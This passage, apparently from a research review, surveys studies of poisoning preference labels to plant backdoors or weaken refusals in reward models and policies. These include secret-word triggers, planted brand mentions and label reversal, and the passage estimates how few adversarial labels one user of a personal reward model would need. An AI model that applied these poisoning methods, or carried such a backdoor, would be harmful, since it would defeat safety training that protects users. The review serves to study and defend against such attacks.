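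The comparison shows that labels can alter the features these models rely on for safety without disturbing their other features. A provider that checked only whether a poisoned reward model still recognized good ordinary answers would not detect the poisoning. A defender can also use the same scores to filter the data. When Shi and colleagues discarded the 4% of pairs that scored lowest, the safety score rose to 94.2 in the smaller model and 96.5 in the larger. Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena votes, which improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance.

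An ordinary rater has no sparse autoencoder, and influential pairs seem harder to find by reading. When Shi and colleagues instead chose pairs using scores from GPT-4o mini, reversing 5% of the labels barely changed the smaller model's safety score (91.9) and lowered its chat score to 76.8. But someone who supplies all the labels for a personal reward model doesn't need to find the most influential few among 100,000 honest ones.

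In another test, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activity of a single safety feature by five. The scores of preferred answers rose by an average of 1.04 in 20 pairs about safety and 0.02 in 20 pairs of general chat. This is good evidence, though from a very small sample, that the feature affects safety scores and little else. The test doesn't show whether refusals of harmless requests and refusals of forbidden ones share the feature, because general chat seldom involves either kind of refusal.

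*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) breaks RewardBench's safety score into parts, which include pairs where the model should prefer a refusal and pairs where it should prefer an answer. A fall in the overall score could come from either group. Shi and colleagues describe one feature as refusal to provide illegal guidance, and illustrate it with a justified refusal to help manipulate opinion polls and a needless refusal to explain how to make an animated image from a cartoon for personal use. If that feature drives the score in both cases, labels against the second refusal would also weaken the model's preference for the first. The two examples are suggestive but can't establish this, and the feature may only respond to words such as "illegal", which both refusals contain.

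No one seems to have trained a reward model on needless-refusal labels alone and then tested it on forbidden requests. Benchmarks that test how well reward models generalize across different preferences are little help. *RMGAP* (2026), one such benchmark, discards any safety item in which one answer is a standard refusal. Caveats have had even less study, and it is unknown whether a reward model that learns to score warnings lower also learns to score refusals lower.

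### What training does to a policy's refusals

Researchers have studied the question much more closely in policies. In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller dataset, could weaken a policy's refusals even when the data were ordinary instructions and answers. In 2024, Luxi He and colleagues gave evidence that some harmless examples weaken refusals more than others, especially those resembling harmful data in the model's internal activity. The same year, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in a range of chat models depended on a single direction, a particular pattern of internal activity. This is close to having one "refuses" feature for every topic. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

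*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) later traced these two features to different positions in the text that a policy reads. At the end of the user's instruction, the policy's internal activity mainly reflects whether the request is harmful, while at the formatting symbols that follow, it mainly reflects whether the policy will refuse. Removing those symbols lowered one Llama 3 model's refusal rate on harmful instructions from 96.0% to 58.9%.

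*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on harmless data changes a policy's recognition of harm or its tendency to comply. It measured an activation direction for each and found the two almost unrelated in the middle layers of a Llama 3 model. After harmless fine-tuning, activity on harmful prompts rose sharply along the compliance direction but barely changed along the harm direction. The model could still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it had become more likely to answer both. A policy can therefore lose its refusals while still recognizing harm, much as the two-feature reward model did when its penalty for harm was too small.

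Estimates of how much harmless data weakens refusals vary widely. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety in two models after training on school mathematics problems, though less than after training on harmful data. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), three models trained on everyday instructions reached harmfulness scores between 0.20 and 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above their starting scores. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) found almost no effect from ordinary data. On one set of harmful prompts, their three models averaged between 1.00 and 1.13 on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). Differences in training settings may explain some of the disagreement.

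Wang and colleagues did weaken refusals by training on ordinary helpful answers to harmless requests that the model had at first tended to refuse. This is the closest match in the policy research to a needless-refusal label. The same three models then averaged between 2.08 and 2.82, compared with about 4.6 to 4.7 after training on openly harmful answers. An automated check for harmful content flagged none of the training examples. The version they tested on everyday instructions refused them about as rarely as before, so the change would have been hard to notice in normal use.

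The effect occurred only when the model had initially refused a large share of the requests and no superficial cue marked those requests out. In one comparison with the same target answers, the average harmfulness score rose from 1.07 to 2.03 as the initial refusal rate rose from 6% to 88%. In another comparison, the model initially refused 91% of requests in one dataset and 94% in a second, but it answered 69% of harmful prompts after training on the first and only 5% after training on the second. In the second dataset, the model could fit the target answers by learning to ignore one predictable cue, so it kept its general tendency to refuse. Each figure comes from a single training run.

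If reward models behave the same way, a person whose labels all concern one narrow topic might change the scores for that topic and little else. The reward model would have to be flexible enough to treat one topic differently from the rest, as a separate model or an adapter trained on the person's labels could be. Basis reward functions combined with a single set of user weights do not have that flexibility. Attackers can also aim for a narrow effect, as Rando and Tramèr did in an attack on one harmful topic.

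Reward models might behave like the policies in these fine-tuning studies, because developers often build them from the same language models that serve as policies, as Shi and colleagues did, and they may inherit the features for harm and refusal. But a policy must refuse or comply based on the request alone, before it has written anything. A reward model evaluates the finished answer, where it can detect harmful content directly, and this could give it a stronger separate score for harm. It also learns from comparisons, whereas the policies in these studies learned to imitate target answers.

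The findings on policies apply more closely to systems that use DPO or KTO, which need no separate reward model, but the match is still incomplete. DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected refusal, so it might weaken refusals faster than imitation does, although its penalty for departing from the reference model works against this.

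## What poisoning studies on shared reward models have found

Most research on deliberately poisoned preference labels has studied models that many people share. In 2023 and 2024, several teams planted adversarial labels in public datasets, trained models on them and measured what changed. Their attackers were a small minority among honest raters, so poisoning the model was harder for them than for someone who supplies every label for a personal reward model. Some of these attackers could also do things an ordinary user can't, such as write the answers themselves.

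### One annotator with a secret word

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest annotator among the many whom a developer asks to label answers. The annotator writes prompts that ask for something harmful and ends each one with a trigger, a secret word. A model without safety training offers two answers. The annotator is supposed to choose the more harmless one and chooses the more harmful one. If the attack works, the reward model learns two opposite rules:

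- without the trigger: r(prompt, harmless answer) > r(prompt, harmful answer)
- with the trigger: r(prompt + trigger, harmless answer) < r(prompt + trigger, harmful answer)

Rando and Tramèr call this backdoor universal because the trigger is meant to work with any request, including requests on subjects that never appeared in the poisoned labels. Earlier backdoors were narrower. One they cite needed only about 100 poisoned examples, but it affected only what the model wrote about a chosen name.

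To simulate the annotator, they took about 42,500 comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train models to be harmless, added the trigger to a random selection of the prompts and reversed the labels for those prompts. They then trained reward models based on Meta's Llama 2, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and tested them on about 2,200 other pairs, once with the original prompt and once with the trigger added. Accuracy is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the answer that the original annotator judged more harmless.

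| Poisoning rate | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

A poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 212 labels, was enough to bring the smaller model's accuracy on triggered prompts below 50%, so it scored the harmful answer higher more often than not. At 5%, it scored the harmful answer higher in about 72% of the triggered pairs. Without poisoning, it had scored the harmless answer higher in about 73% of the same pairs, so the poisoned model could apparently still distinguish the two answers and reversed its ranking when the trigger was present. This would also explain why doubling the rate to 10% made little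 further difference.

The attacker did not have to choose the labels carefully. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned only the most harmful conversations, or only conversations about murder, the results were broadly similar to those from random selection. Six other triggers also worked on the reward model, including one that was a single token (a word or part of one). But in Shi and colleagues' experiments with reversed labels, careful selection made a very large difference, probably because those labels had no trigger and honest labels on similar prompts counteracted them.

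### From the reward model to the policy

Rando and Tramèr next used the poisoned 7B reward models to train policies of both sizes with PPO. They gave each policy 224 test prompts, with and without the trigger, and had a clean reward model score the answers. They removed the trigger from the prompts before scoring, so any difference in score came from the answers.

The policies were much harder to poison than the reward models, partly because the annotator loses control once the policy writes the answers and the reward model scores them. With 4% of the labels poisoned, the 7B reward model preferred the harmful answer in about 70% of triggered pairs, yet the policies still answered triggered prompts safely. The backdoor appeared in the policies at about 5%, or roughly 2,100 labels, and became stronger at 10%. The larger policy was no more resistant than the smaller one.

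Two changes lowered the threshold to 3%. One was training for two epochs, or passes through the prompts, instead of one, although this produced a weaker backdoor than a single epoch at 5%. The other was poisoning only conversations about murder, which worked well on that topic but had little effect on other harmful topics.

To test whether reinforcement learning was responsible for the universal effect, Rando and Tramèr also trained 7B policies on the poisoned data with supervised fine-tuning alone, which teaches the policy to imitate the preferred answers without using a reward model. At poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, where the PPO attack had succeeded, the backdoor did not carry over to new prompts and topics. They attribute the difference to PPO's greater ability to generalize. A plausible mechanism is that imitation teaches the policy particular harmful answers to particular prompts,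 while a poisoned reward model gives a high score to any kind of harmful answer the policy tries. The experiment shows that the reinforcement learning stage was necessary in this set-up, but it doesn't test this mechanism.

Rando and Tramèr's attack depends on the assumptions that nobody checks the labels for quality and that PPO reuses the prompts from the reward model's training, so the policy is also trained on prompts containing the trigger. Both assumptions fit the procedure that Anthropic's researchers described in 2022, in which a single annotator wrote the prompt and ranked the answers. Splitting these jobs between two people would make the attack harder.

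Another weakness is that some of the policies became unstable and gave very short, uninformative answers to ordinary prompts without the trigger, especially at a poisoning rate of 10%. The policies' average harmlessness score on these prompts held steady as the poisoning rate rose, which suggests that the backdoor would be difficult to notice. But an answer with no content is harmless, so a test of harmlessness would miss this damage. A developer who also measured usefulness might catch it.

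Rando and Tramèr conclude that RLHF is surprisingly robust, since an attacker may find it impractical to supply 5% of a large developer's labels. That reasoning hardly applies to a personal reward model, where one person can easily supply 5% of the labels, or all of them. The number of labels may then matter more than the poisoning rate.

### What the trigger gains

A trigger word helps an annotator who has to hide the attack. A developer who tests the reward model on ordinary prompts will see normal accuracy, and other users will get safe answers unless the attacker has told them the word.

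Besides hiding the attack, the trigger keeps the attacker's labels from competing with honest ones. Honest annotators never use the secret word, so the attacker's labels, though only 0.5% of the dataset, are all the evidence about what to do when the word is present. Without a trigger, the attacker's labels have to outweigh honest labels that point the other way. When Shi and colleagues reversed 5% of their labels at random, without a trigger, the safety score of their larger reward model fell by only one point. The two experiments used different data and tests, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large.

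A person with a personal reward model supplies all of its labels, so there is no honest majority to outweigh them. They are also the only person who receives the changed answers, so they don't need a trigger to hide the changes from other users. A trigger would be useful to them mainly if the provider ran its own test prompts on each personal model, because a model that misbehaved only after a secret word could pass the test.

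Some personal reward models could not learn a trigger even if the user wanted them to. A model that applies the same user weights to every prompt would respond to a trigger only if one of its basis reward functions already did. A separate reward model or an adapter is flexible enough to learn one.

### Best-of-Venom and planted answers

An attack without a trigger is meant to change the policy's answers to everyone. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a policy mention a chosen company, group or organization favourably or unfavourably. They had commercial and political manipulation in mind, such as a marketing team that wants an assistant to praise its products. Their attacker adds new comparisons to a public preference dataset and waits for developers to use it.

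The attacker in this study writes the answers. Baumgärtner and colleagues took existing prompts and had Google's PaLM 2 produce answers similar to the ones people had preferred, but mentioning the target. Most of the new comparisons ranked one of these answers above one that people had rejected. The others trained the reward model to favour the right sentiment, by ranking an answer that mentioned the target with the wrong sentiment below either one with the right sentiment or one that didn't mention the target.

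They added 3,500 poisoned comparisons to a dataset of 349,000 comparisons between Reddit answers, labeled using users' votes, for a poisoning rate of 1%. They also added 2,000 to the 44,000 comparisons in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, for a rate of 4.6%. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy 11 billion, and both came from Google's FLAN-T5 family. In each of three rounds, the team used best-of-N sampling with 32 answers to each prompt and trained the policy on the winning answers.

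The poisoned reward models learned the pattern. On Anthropic's data, they scored the planted answer above the answer people had preferred in 87.8% of pairs on average, compared with 22.2% for a clean reward model. On the Reddit data, they did so in 89.8% of pairs, compared with 64.7% for a clean model. Accuracy on the original comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a standard test would not detect this attack either.

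Baumgärtner and colleagues tested 24 versions of the attack, combining six targets, two sentiments and two datasets. They counted a version as successful if mentions of the target with the intended sentiment became more frequent from round to round and reached at least 10% of the policy's top-scoring answers. Eighteen versions succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable versions, at least 95% of those answers praised the target after three rounds. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five versions they stayed at about 3% or less.

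Some of these attacks probably work too well for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, because a policy that praises the same soft drink in nearly every answer will attract attention. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that a real attacker might want to limit the mentions to certain prompts, which would reintroduce something like a trigger.

The poisoned reward model was only partly responsible for these results, because the attacker's answers were also among the examples that the policy imitated before the reward-based training began. The policy therefore already produced some of the wanted mentions. When the team used a clean reward model to choose among the poisoned policy's answers, it seldom picked answers with those mentions until most of the answers contained them. The attack succeeded in every version where the policy mentioned the target in more than 5.3% of its answers at the outset.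 Baumgärtner and colleagues infer that an attacker who could poison only the reward model would probably need a target that the policy already mentions fairly often.

If a user can give labels but cannot write training examples, their labels can make an answer more common only if the policy sometimes gives it.

### Attackers who can only reverse labels

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *RLHFPoison*, gave their attacker less power over the data: the attacker could only reverse labels on existing prompts and answers. They tried to make a policy write longer answers, which cost more where companies charge by the token, without making the policy noticeably less safe.

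Wang and colleagues' method, RankPoison, first finds comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer. It then keeps those where a clean reward model gives the two answers similar scores, because reversing these should do less harm to safety. Finally, it reverses the labels on the pairs that differ most in length. Wang and colleagues applied it to 5% of the harmlessness labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of about 330,000 comparisons, and trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA policy with PPO. They compared it with reversing the same number of labels at random among comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer.

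| Result | No attack | Random selection | RankPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 63.10 | 73.51 | 85.63 |
| Answers longer than the clean policy's | n/a | 57.09% | 73.10% |
| Answers that a moderation model judged harmful | 7.41% | 13.65% | 9.90% |

The last row is the most relevant to adversarial labels against refusals. The experiment did not aim to produce harmful answers, but the random reversals, chosen only because they favoured longer answers, nearly doubled the share of harmful ones. This fits the account that training spreads credit over every difference between two answers. In data labelled for harmlessness, a label that favours the longer answer often also favours the more harmful one.

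RankPoison reduced this side effect by avoiding the pairs in which the answers differed most in safety. When Wang and colleagues left out that step, 82.41% of the answers were longer than the clean policy's, but 16.67% were harmful. They also tried using a common word at the start of a question as the trigger. The poisoned policy gave longer answers to 70.15% of questions with the trigger and 54.37% of those without it, so the effect may have spread to other questions much more than it would with a secret word.

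RankPoison assumes that the attacker can see the whole dataset, which a single annotator normally could not. Wang and colleagues call this a worst case and leave the study of attackers with partial access to later research. The gain over random selection measures how much full access helps the attacker. The simplest defence they tried, discarding the 5% of examples that the model fitted worst, lowered the share of longer answers from 73.10% to 65.31% but raised the share of harmful answers to 11.96%.

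Attacks with a smaller target need fewer labels. In *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied attackers who want to raise or lower the score of one item, such as a product or a single answer, and can only reverse a limited number of labels. One family of their methods uses the mathematics of the training process to estimate which labels matter most. Another finds comparisons involving items similar to the target and reverses their labels in the attacker's favour.

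For language models, Wu and colleagues used the second approach on a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 30,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA reward model. Reversing 0.3% of the labels, or about 90, raised the score of the answer that the clean model had ranked lowest, with a 100% success rate. They explain that the dataset's prompts vary little and many of its answers are nearly identical, so a few reversals can cover almost everything that resembles the target. They ran the language-model experiment only once because of its cost.

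The attack also affected the policy. For a randomly chosen target answer, which the clean policy gave less than 1% of the time, the success rate was 93% after Wu and colleagues reversed 1% of the labels and 99% after they reversed 5%. These results need not conflict with Rando and Tramèr's threshold, because changing one answer to one prompt is a far smaller change than making a policy comply with harmful requests on every topic. Wu and colleagues could also choose the most useful labels in the dataset to reverse.

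Outside language models, the success of poisoning attacks has depended heavily on the data. With 5% of the labels reversed, the best attack always succeeded on Amazon product reviews but only about half the time in Atari video games. On the Amazon data, a linear reward model, which scores an item by a weighted sum of its features, needed twice as many reversed labels as a neural network before the attack always succeeded. A personal reward model that gives each user a set of weights on basis reward functions is also linear in those weights, but it has far fewer of them, so this result is at most a hint that such models might tolerate slightly more reversed labels.

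Wu and colleagues tested defences that remove unusual examples or examples the model fits badly, or that add randomness to training. None had a significant effect in the language-model experiment. The team recommends having many annotators each label a small part of the data. The larger version of PKU-SafeRLHF had only 70 annotators, so four dishonest ones could poison nearly 6% of it. The team also suggests asking several people about each comparison and taking the majority's answer, which is impossible when the aim is to learn what one person prefers.

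### PoisonBench and the differences between models

Each of these experiments used one or two families of models. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) ran the same attacks on 21 models, the newest of which were Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They mostly used DPO, which needs no separate reward model. Both attacks used a common short question at the end of the prompt as the trigger.

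In the first attack, Fu and colleagues used a language model to rewrite preferred answers to mention a company, a politician or a political issue. They poisoned 3% of Anthropic's comparisons this way and measured how much more often the triggered policy mentioned the target than a clean policy did. In the second attack, they reversed labels without changing the answers. They chose pairs that differed in one quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, but were otherwise similar, and poisoned 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset. They measured the fall in that quality with a separate reward model. The table shows averages over four targets and four qualities for some of the models.

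| Model | Planted content: rise in mentions (percentage points) | Reversed labels: fall in quality (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.87 | 20.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 11.97 | 24.00 |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.52 | 29.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.42 | 28.73 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.67 | 26.89 |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 81.90 | 28.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.00 | 27.62 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 78.27 | 30.85 |

Planting content worked very well on some models and hardly at all on others. Size did not explain the difference, because the larger Llama 2 model was more resistant than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen 2.5 model was much less resistant than its smaller version. Reversing labels worked more consistently across models. Yi 1.5 9B was almost completely resistant to planted content but lost about as much quality as the other models when the attacker reversed labels. This makes a naturally resistant model harder to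 find, since labels are the part of the data that users control.

Poisoning reduced helpfulness by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty by at most 12. Harmlessness, the quality closest to the concern with refusals, was measured only in a smaller test on Llama 2 7B with Anthropic's data. It fell by 22.7 points with DPO and by 15.9 with identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant designed to overfit less. Fu and colleagues suggest that this design partly explains IPO's resistance. rDPO, a method designed to tolerate noisy labels, did little better than plain DPO, perhaps because adversarial labels, unlike noise, are consistent.

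Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate between 0.01% and 5% and found that the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rose roughly in a straight line. For one target and Llama 3 8B, the fitted equation was

log(frequency of mentions) = 143.37 × (poisoning rate) − 7.41

If the logarithm is natural, each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. The equation gives a frequency of 0.25% of answers at a poisoning rate of 1%, and 4.5% at a rate of 3%, which is close to the 5.6 percentage point increase that Fu and colleagues measured. They interpret the relationship as a sign that very little poisoned data can change a model substantially. For this target, their equation suggests a milder reading, because the effect stays small in absolute terms until the poisoning rate reaches a few per cent, although the frequencies for other targets rose at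 much lower rates.

A trigger can be a general condition rather than a fixed phrase. In another experiment, Fu and colleagues stated the current year in every prompt, then reversed the preference labels for 2024 and 2025 and kept honest labels for 2022 and 2023. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the earlier years and about 27 for the later ones. It was also low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), which were not in the training data, so the model had learned something like "later than 2023". Someone with a sufficiently flexible personal reward model might tie a change to a general context, such as a type of conversation.

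### What each attacker controls

The attacks are hard to rank by poisoning rate alone because the attackers had different capabilities. The last row of the table describes a typical user of a product that learns from ratings.

| Attacker | Prompts | Answers | Labels | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | The attacker writes them | A model without safety training writes them | The attacker prefers the more harmful answer | Yes |
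| Baumgärtner and colleagues | Already in the dataset | The attacker writes the planted ones | The attacker labels the new pairs | No |
| Wang and colleagues (RankPoison) | Already in the dataset | Already in the dataset | The attacker sees all the data and reverses selected labels | In one version |
| Wu and colleagues | Already in the dataset | Already in the dataset | The attacker sees the data and reverses selected labels | No |
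| Fu and colleagues, planted content | The attacker adds the trigger | The attacker rewrites the preferred ones | Unchanged | Yes |
| Fu and colleagues, reversed labels | The attacker adds the trigger | Already in the dataset | The attacker reverses selected labels | Yes |
| User of a product | The user writes them | The product's policy writes them | The user gives them | If the user wants one |

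Rando and Tramèr's annotator is the closest match to the user, since both write prompts and judge a model's answers. The main difference is that the annotator judges a model that has had no safety training and often complies, so there is usually a harmful answer to prefer. A user who asks a finished assistant for something forbidden will mostly see refusals, and may have to settle for labeling answers to harmless requests.

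The planted-content attacks are the least relevant to such a user. They show that preference training can spread text an attacker has written, but the user of an ordinary rating button cannot submit text. The three attacks that reverse existing labels are moderately relevant. Their attackers can change only a small part of a large dataset, so they have to pick which labels to reverse, whereas a person who provides all the labels does not.

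None of these attackers tried to make a model comply with harmful requests in general without a trigger, which is what a person who rewards compliance and penalizes refusals would be doing. The closest result is from Wang and colleagues, whose attack favoured longer answers and, as a side effect, led the model to give more harmful answers.

The models are also old and small by current standards, so the exact thresholds may not hold for today's assistants. In 2025, Hillel and colleagues studied a more realistic attacker, an ordinary user who votes on answers. In 2026, Shi and colleagues poisoned reward models from a more recent family, Llama 3.2.

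Peng and colleagues' 2026 result on complaints about justified refusals is perhaps the most informative about labels without a trigger, even though it involved no attack. The complaints made up only 0.3% of the data, a lower rate than any in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. They probably had a large effect because few of the other labels concerned refusals, so little in the data contradicted them, as is also the case for labels on triggered prompts. An attack's share of the labels on the same kind of comparison may therefore predict its strength better than its share of the whole dataset.

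## How few labels are enough when one person gives them all

When every label a user gives a personal reward model is adversarial, the poisoning rate is 100%, whether the user gives one label or a thousand. A model trained on one such label may behave quite differently from a model trained on a thousand, because the labels first have to overcome any preference for refusals the model started with. With only one rater, the number of labels is therefore more informative than the poisoning rate, provided one also knows how strong the starting preference is and how firmly the training method holds the model to it.

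### A threshold for a single weight

A toy model illustrates how these quantities might combine. It is not a result from any study, so any conclusions it supports about real systems are inferences.

Suppose that training can adjust only one number, d, which raises the score of complying with a forbidden request relative to refusing it. When d is 0, the base model favours refusal by a margin m, so

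score of compliance − score of refusal = d − m

One user gives n labels in favour of compliance, while h honest labels favour refusal. A penalty of (L/2)d² keeps d close to 0, and a larger L keeps it closer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the total loss is

loss = n × log(1 + exp(m − d)) + h × log(1 + exp(d − m)) + (L/2)d²

The loss is lowest where the upward push on d from the n labels equals the downward push from the h labels and the penalty:

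n × P(refusal preferred) = h × P(compliance preferred) + L × d

Both probabilities are the model's own predictions. When compliance and refusal tie, each probability is one half and d equals m, so n/2 = h/2 + Lm, or

n = h + 2Lm

One more label than this puts compliance ahead.

| Margin m | Penalty L | Honest labels h | Labels needed for a tie | Poisoning rate at the tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 100% |
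| 2 | 10 | 0 | 40 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 100 | 104 | 51% |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,004 | 50% |

The poisoning rate does not reflect the tenfold difference between the first two rows. In the last row, the attacker has to outvote the other labelers and needs only four more labels to overcome the base model's preference.

The first ten labels have more effect than the next ninety. With m = 2, L = 1 and no honest labels, the first label cuts refusal's lead from 2 to 1.23. After ten labels, compliance leads by 0.90, and after a hundred it leads by 2.95.

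The count also depends on how much the two answers differ in the property that d controls. If the difference is s instead of 1, the threshold becomes

n = h + 2Lm/s²

With L = 1 and m = 2, a tie takes one label if the two answers differ twice as much, and 16 if they differ half as much. A flat refusal probably differs a lot from full compliance, while a missing caveat is a small difference.

A provider could raise L to slow the attacker down, but the same formula applies to an honest person whose permitted taste differs from the base model's by the same margin. If the attacker needs 40 labels, a person who wants film reviews that much blunter also needs 40.

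Only honest labels on the same kind of comparison as the adversarial ones count toward h. Rando and Tramèr's 212 labels were enough because no honest label concerned a prompt with their trigger. A user's identity has a similar effect in a personal reward model, because h is close to zero for everything that person asks.

Real designs differ in their starting margin. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same squared penalty, but theirs pulls all the user weights towards zero, where the model scores every answer equally. Refusals therefore start with no advantage (m = 0), and in the toy model one unopposed label would put compliance ahead. Any protection would have to come from the policy. Cai and colleagues start with weights learned from many people, which may already favour refusals. In their experiments, they adjust these weights with a single training step per user, which limits the change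 much as a large L would.

### Bounds for an attacker who writes the data

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study a more general version of this problem in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. Their attacker supplies labelled pairs until training produces a policy very close to a chosen target. They work out how many pairs this takes when the attacker writes the whole dataset, as the user of a personal reward model might, and when the attacker adds to existing labels.

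For RLHF with a penalty for departing from the reference model, an attacker who writes the whole dataset needs at most this many pairs, rounded up:

λ × ‖ω‖² / 0.278

Here λ sets the penalty on large reward parameters, as L does in the toy model. ‖ω‖ is the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) of the reward parameters that would lead training to the target policy. The constant is the largest possible value of x/(1 + eˣ), where x is the difference between the trained model's scores for the two answers in a pair. A label has little effect when x is tiny, because the answers hardly differ, or when x is large, because the model already scores the preferred answer much higher. Labels are most efficient when x is about 1.28.

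With λ = 1 and ‖ω‖ = 2, the bound is 15 pairs, and with λ = 10 it is 144. The toy model gave 4 and 40 because its labels only had to cancel an existing preference, whereas these labels have to build a complete reward from zero.

The bound also depends on how the policy is trained. The reward that leads to the target policy is β times the difference between the log probabilities that the target and the reference model assign to each answer, so a larger β, or a target further from the reference model, requires larger reward parameters. Since the bound contains the square of the parameter vector's length, doubling β quadruples the bound. Without the penalty for departing from the reference model, the bound grows with the number of possible prompts times the number of possible answers, which is too large in a language model for the bound to be of much practical use.

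When N labels already exist and each conversation consists of one prompt and one answer, the bound becomes

(λ × ‖ω‖² + 2N × ‖ω‖) / 0.278

For λ = 1, ‖ω‖ = 2 and 10,000 existing labels, the bound is about 144,000 pairs. As in the toy model, it grows in direct proportion to the number of existing labels, N. But N includes labels on unrelated subjects and even labels that favour the attacker's target, so the bound can greatly overstate the number of pairs the attacker needs. For example, the attacker needs none if the existing data already lead to the target policy.

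A lower bound would be more useful to a defender, because it would show that some number of labels is too few. Nika and colleagues prove lower bounds only for DPO. When the attacker writes all the data, the lower bound on the number of pairs needed grows with the squared distance between the target policy's parameters and the reference model's. When there are other labels, their number is subtracted from the bound, so with a large dataset it can fall below zero and rule nothing out. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes more resistant to poisoning, relative to RLHF, as the target gets further from the reference model.

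All these results make the strong assumption that the attacker, given one answer and any list of numbers, can find a second answer whose features differ from the first's by approximately those numbers. The attack then consists of many copies of one ideal pair. An ordinary user cannot construct such a pair, because the policy writes the answers and the user only picks between them. The theory also assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and it leaves attackers who can only reverse labels to later work.

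Nika and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, an assumption that fits personal reward models rather well. It exactly describes a system that mixes frozen basis reward functions for each user, though it is a crude description of a whole language model.

### How many labels honest users need

Research on personalization measures how many labels a cooperative person has to supply before the model adapts. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to compare 30 pairs of answers each. They fitted each volunteer's weights to the first 15 choices and used the other 15 to test personalized answers against GPT-4o's default ones. Volunteers preferred the personalized answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4% to 76.6%), so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain.

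So few labels were enough partly because the system chose the questions. In tests with simulated users, 15 carefully chosen comparisons worked as well as more than 40 random ones. Training a separate reward model for each simulated user took about 25 times as many labels as fitting the weights. An adversarial user of such a system would also need few labels, although the questions might never be about refusals.

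Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, proposed almost the same design and tested it on 500 simulated users. Each user either liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or the number of adverbs. The model was not given these properties and learned its own features from other simulated raters. After 10 labels from a new user, it predicted about 70% of that user's choices, and 30 labels were enough for it to adapt well.

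Barreto and colleagues also tried adapting small neural networks with several layers to the same 10 labels, but these did poorly, probably because they had too many parameters for so little data. An adversary may therefore need more labels to redirect a flexible personal model than to shift a few weights, though the flexible model can learn things the weights cannot express. An ordinary reward model learns from pooled labels without distinguishing between raters. Fitting new weights to its features did no better than leaving it unchanged, so the features apparently missed how the users differed.

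Tests with real annotators have produced much weaker results. Cai and colleagues tested their system on PRISM and on Reddit summaries compared by paid annotators, with people whose labels were not in the training data. The comparison model in the table was trained on pooled labels and did not adapt to individual users.

| Data | Labels from each new user | Accuracy of the shared model | Accuracy after adaptation |
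|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Those from about three conversations | 64.2% | 65.2% |
| Reddit summaries, 100 training pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 67.8% | 69.6% |
| Reddit summaries, 150 training pairs per earlier user | 50 pairs | 68.2% | 69.8% |

Some of this gain comes from using a newer pretrained model. With the older model, which most of the competing methods used, the adapted accuracies were 64.9%, 69.0% and 69.5%. Fifty labels from a real person improved predictions by little more than one percentage point, whereas ten labels from a simulated person had a large effect. One difference is that Barreto and colleagues' simulated users applied the same rule every time and never made a mistake.

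### Real preferences and planted ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested directly whether real people's labels contain anything for a personal reward model to learn. They divided each user's weights into two parts:

user weights = shared weights + personal deviation

Training uses everyone's labels to fit the shared weights and each person's own labels to fit that person's deviation. A penalty keeps the deviations small, so a deviation plays much the same role as d in the toy model. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves an ordinary shared reward model, and the change in accuracy shows how much the personal part contributed.

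The team used PRISM, with 1,029 users, and Community Alignment, a five-country dataset from which they took 200 English-language users with a median of 225 pairs each. Both datasets record who gave each label. The team built their models on an existing reward model with 8 billion parameters.

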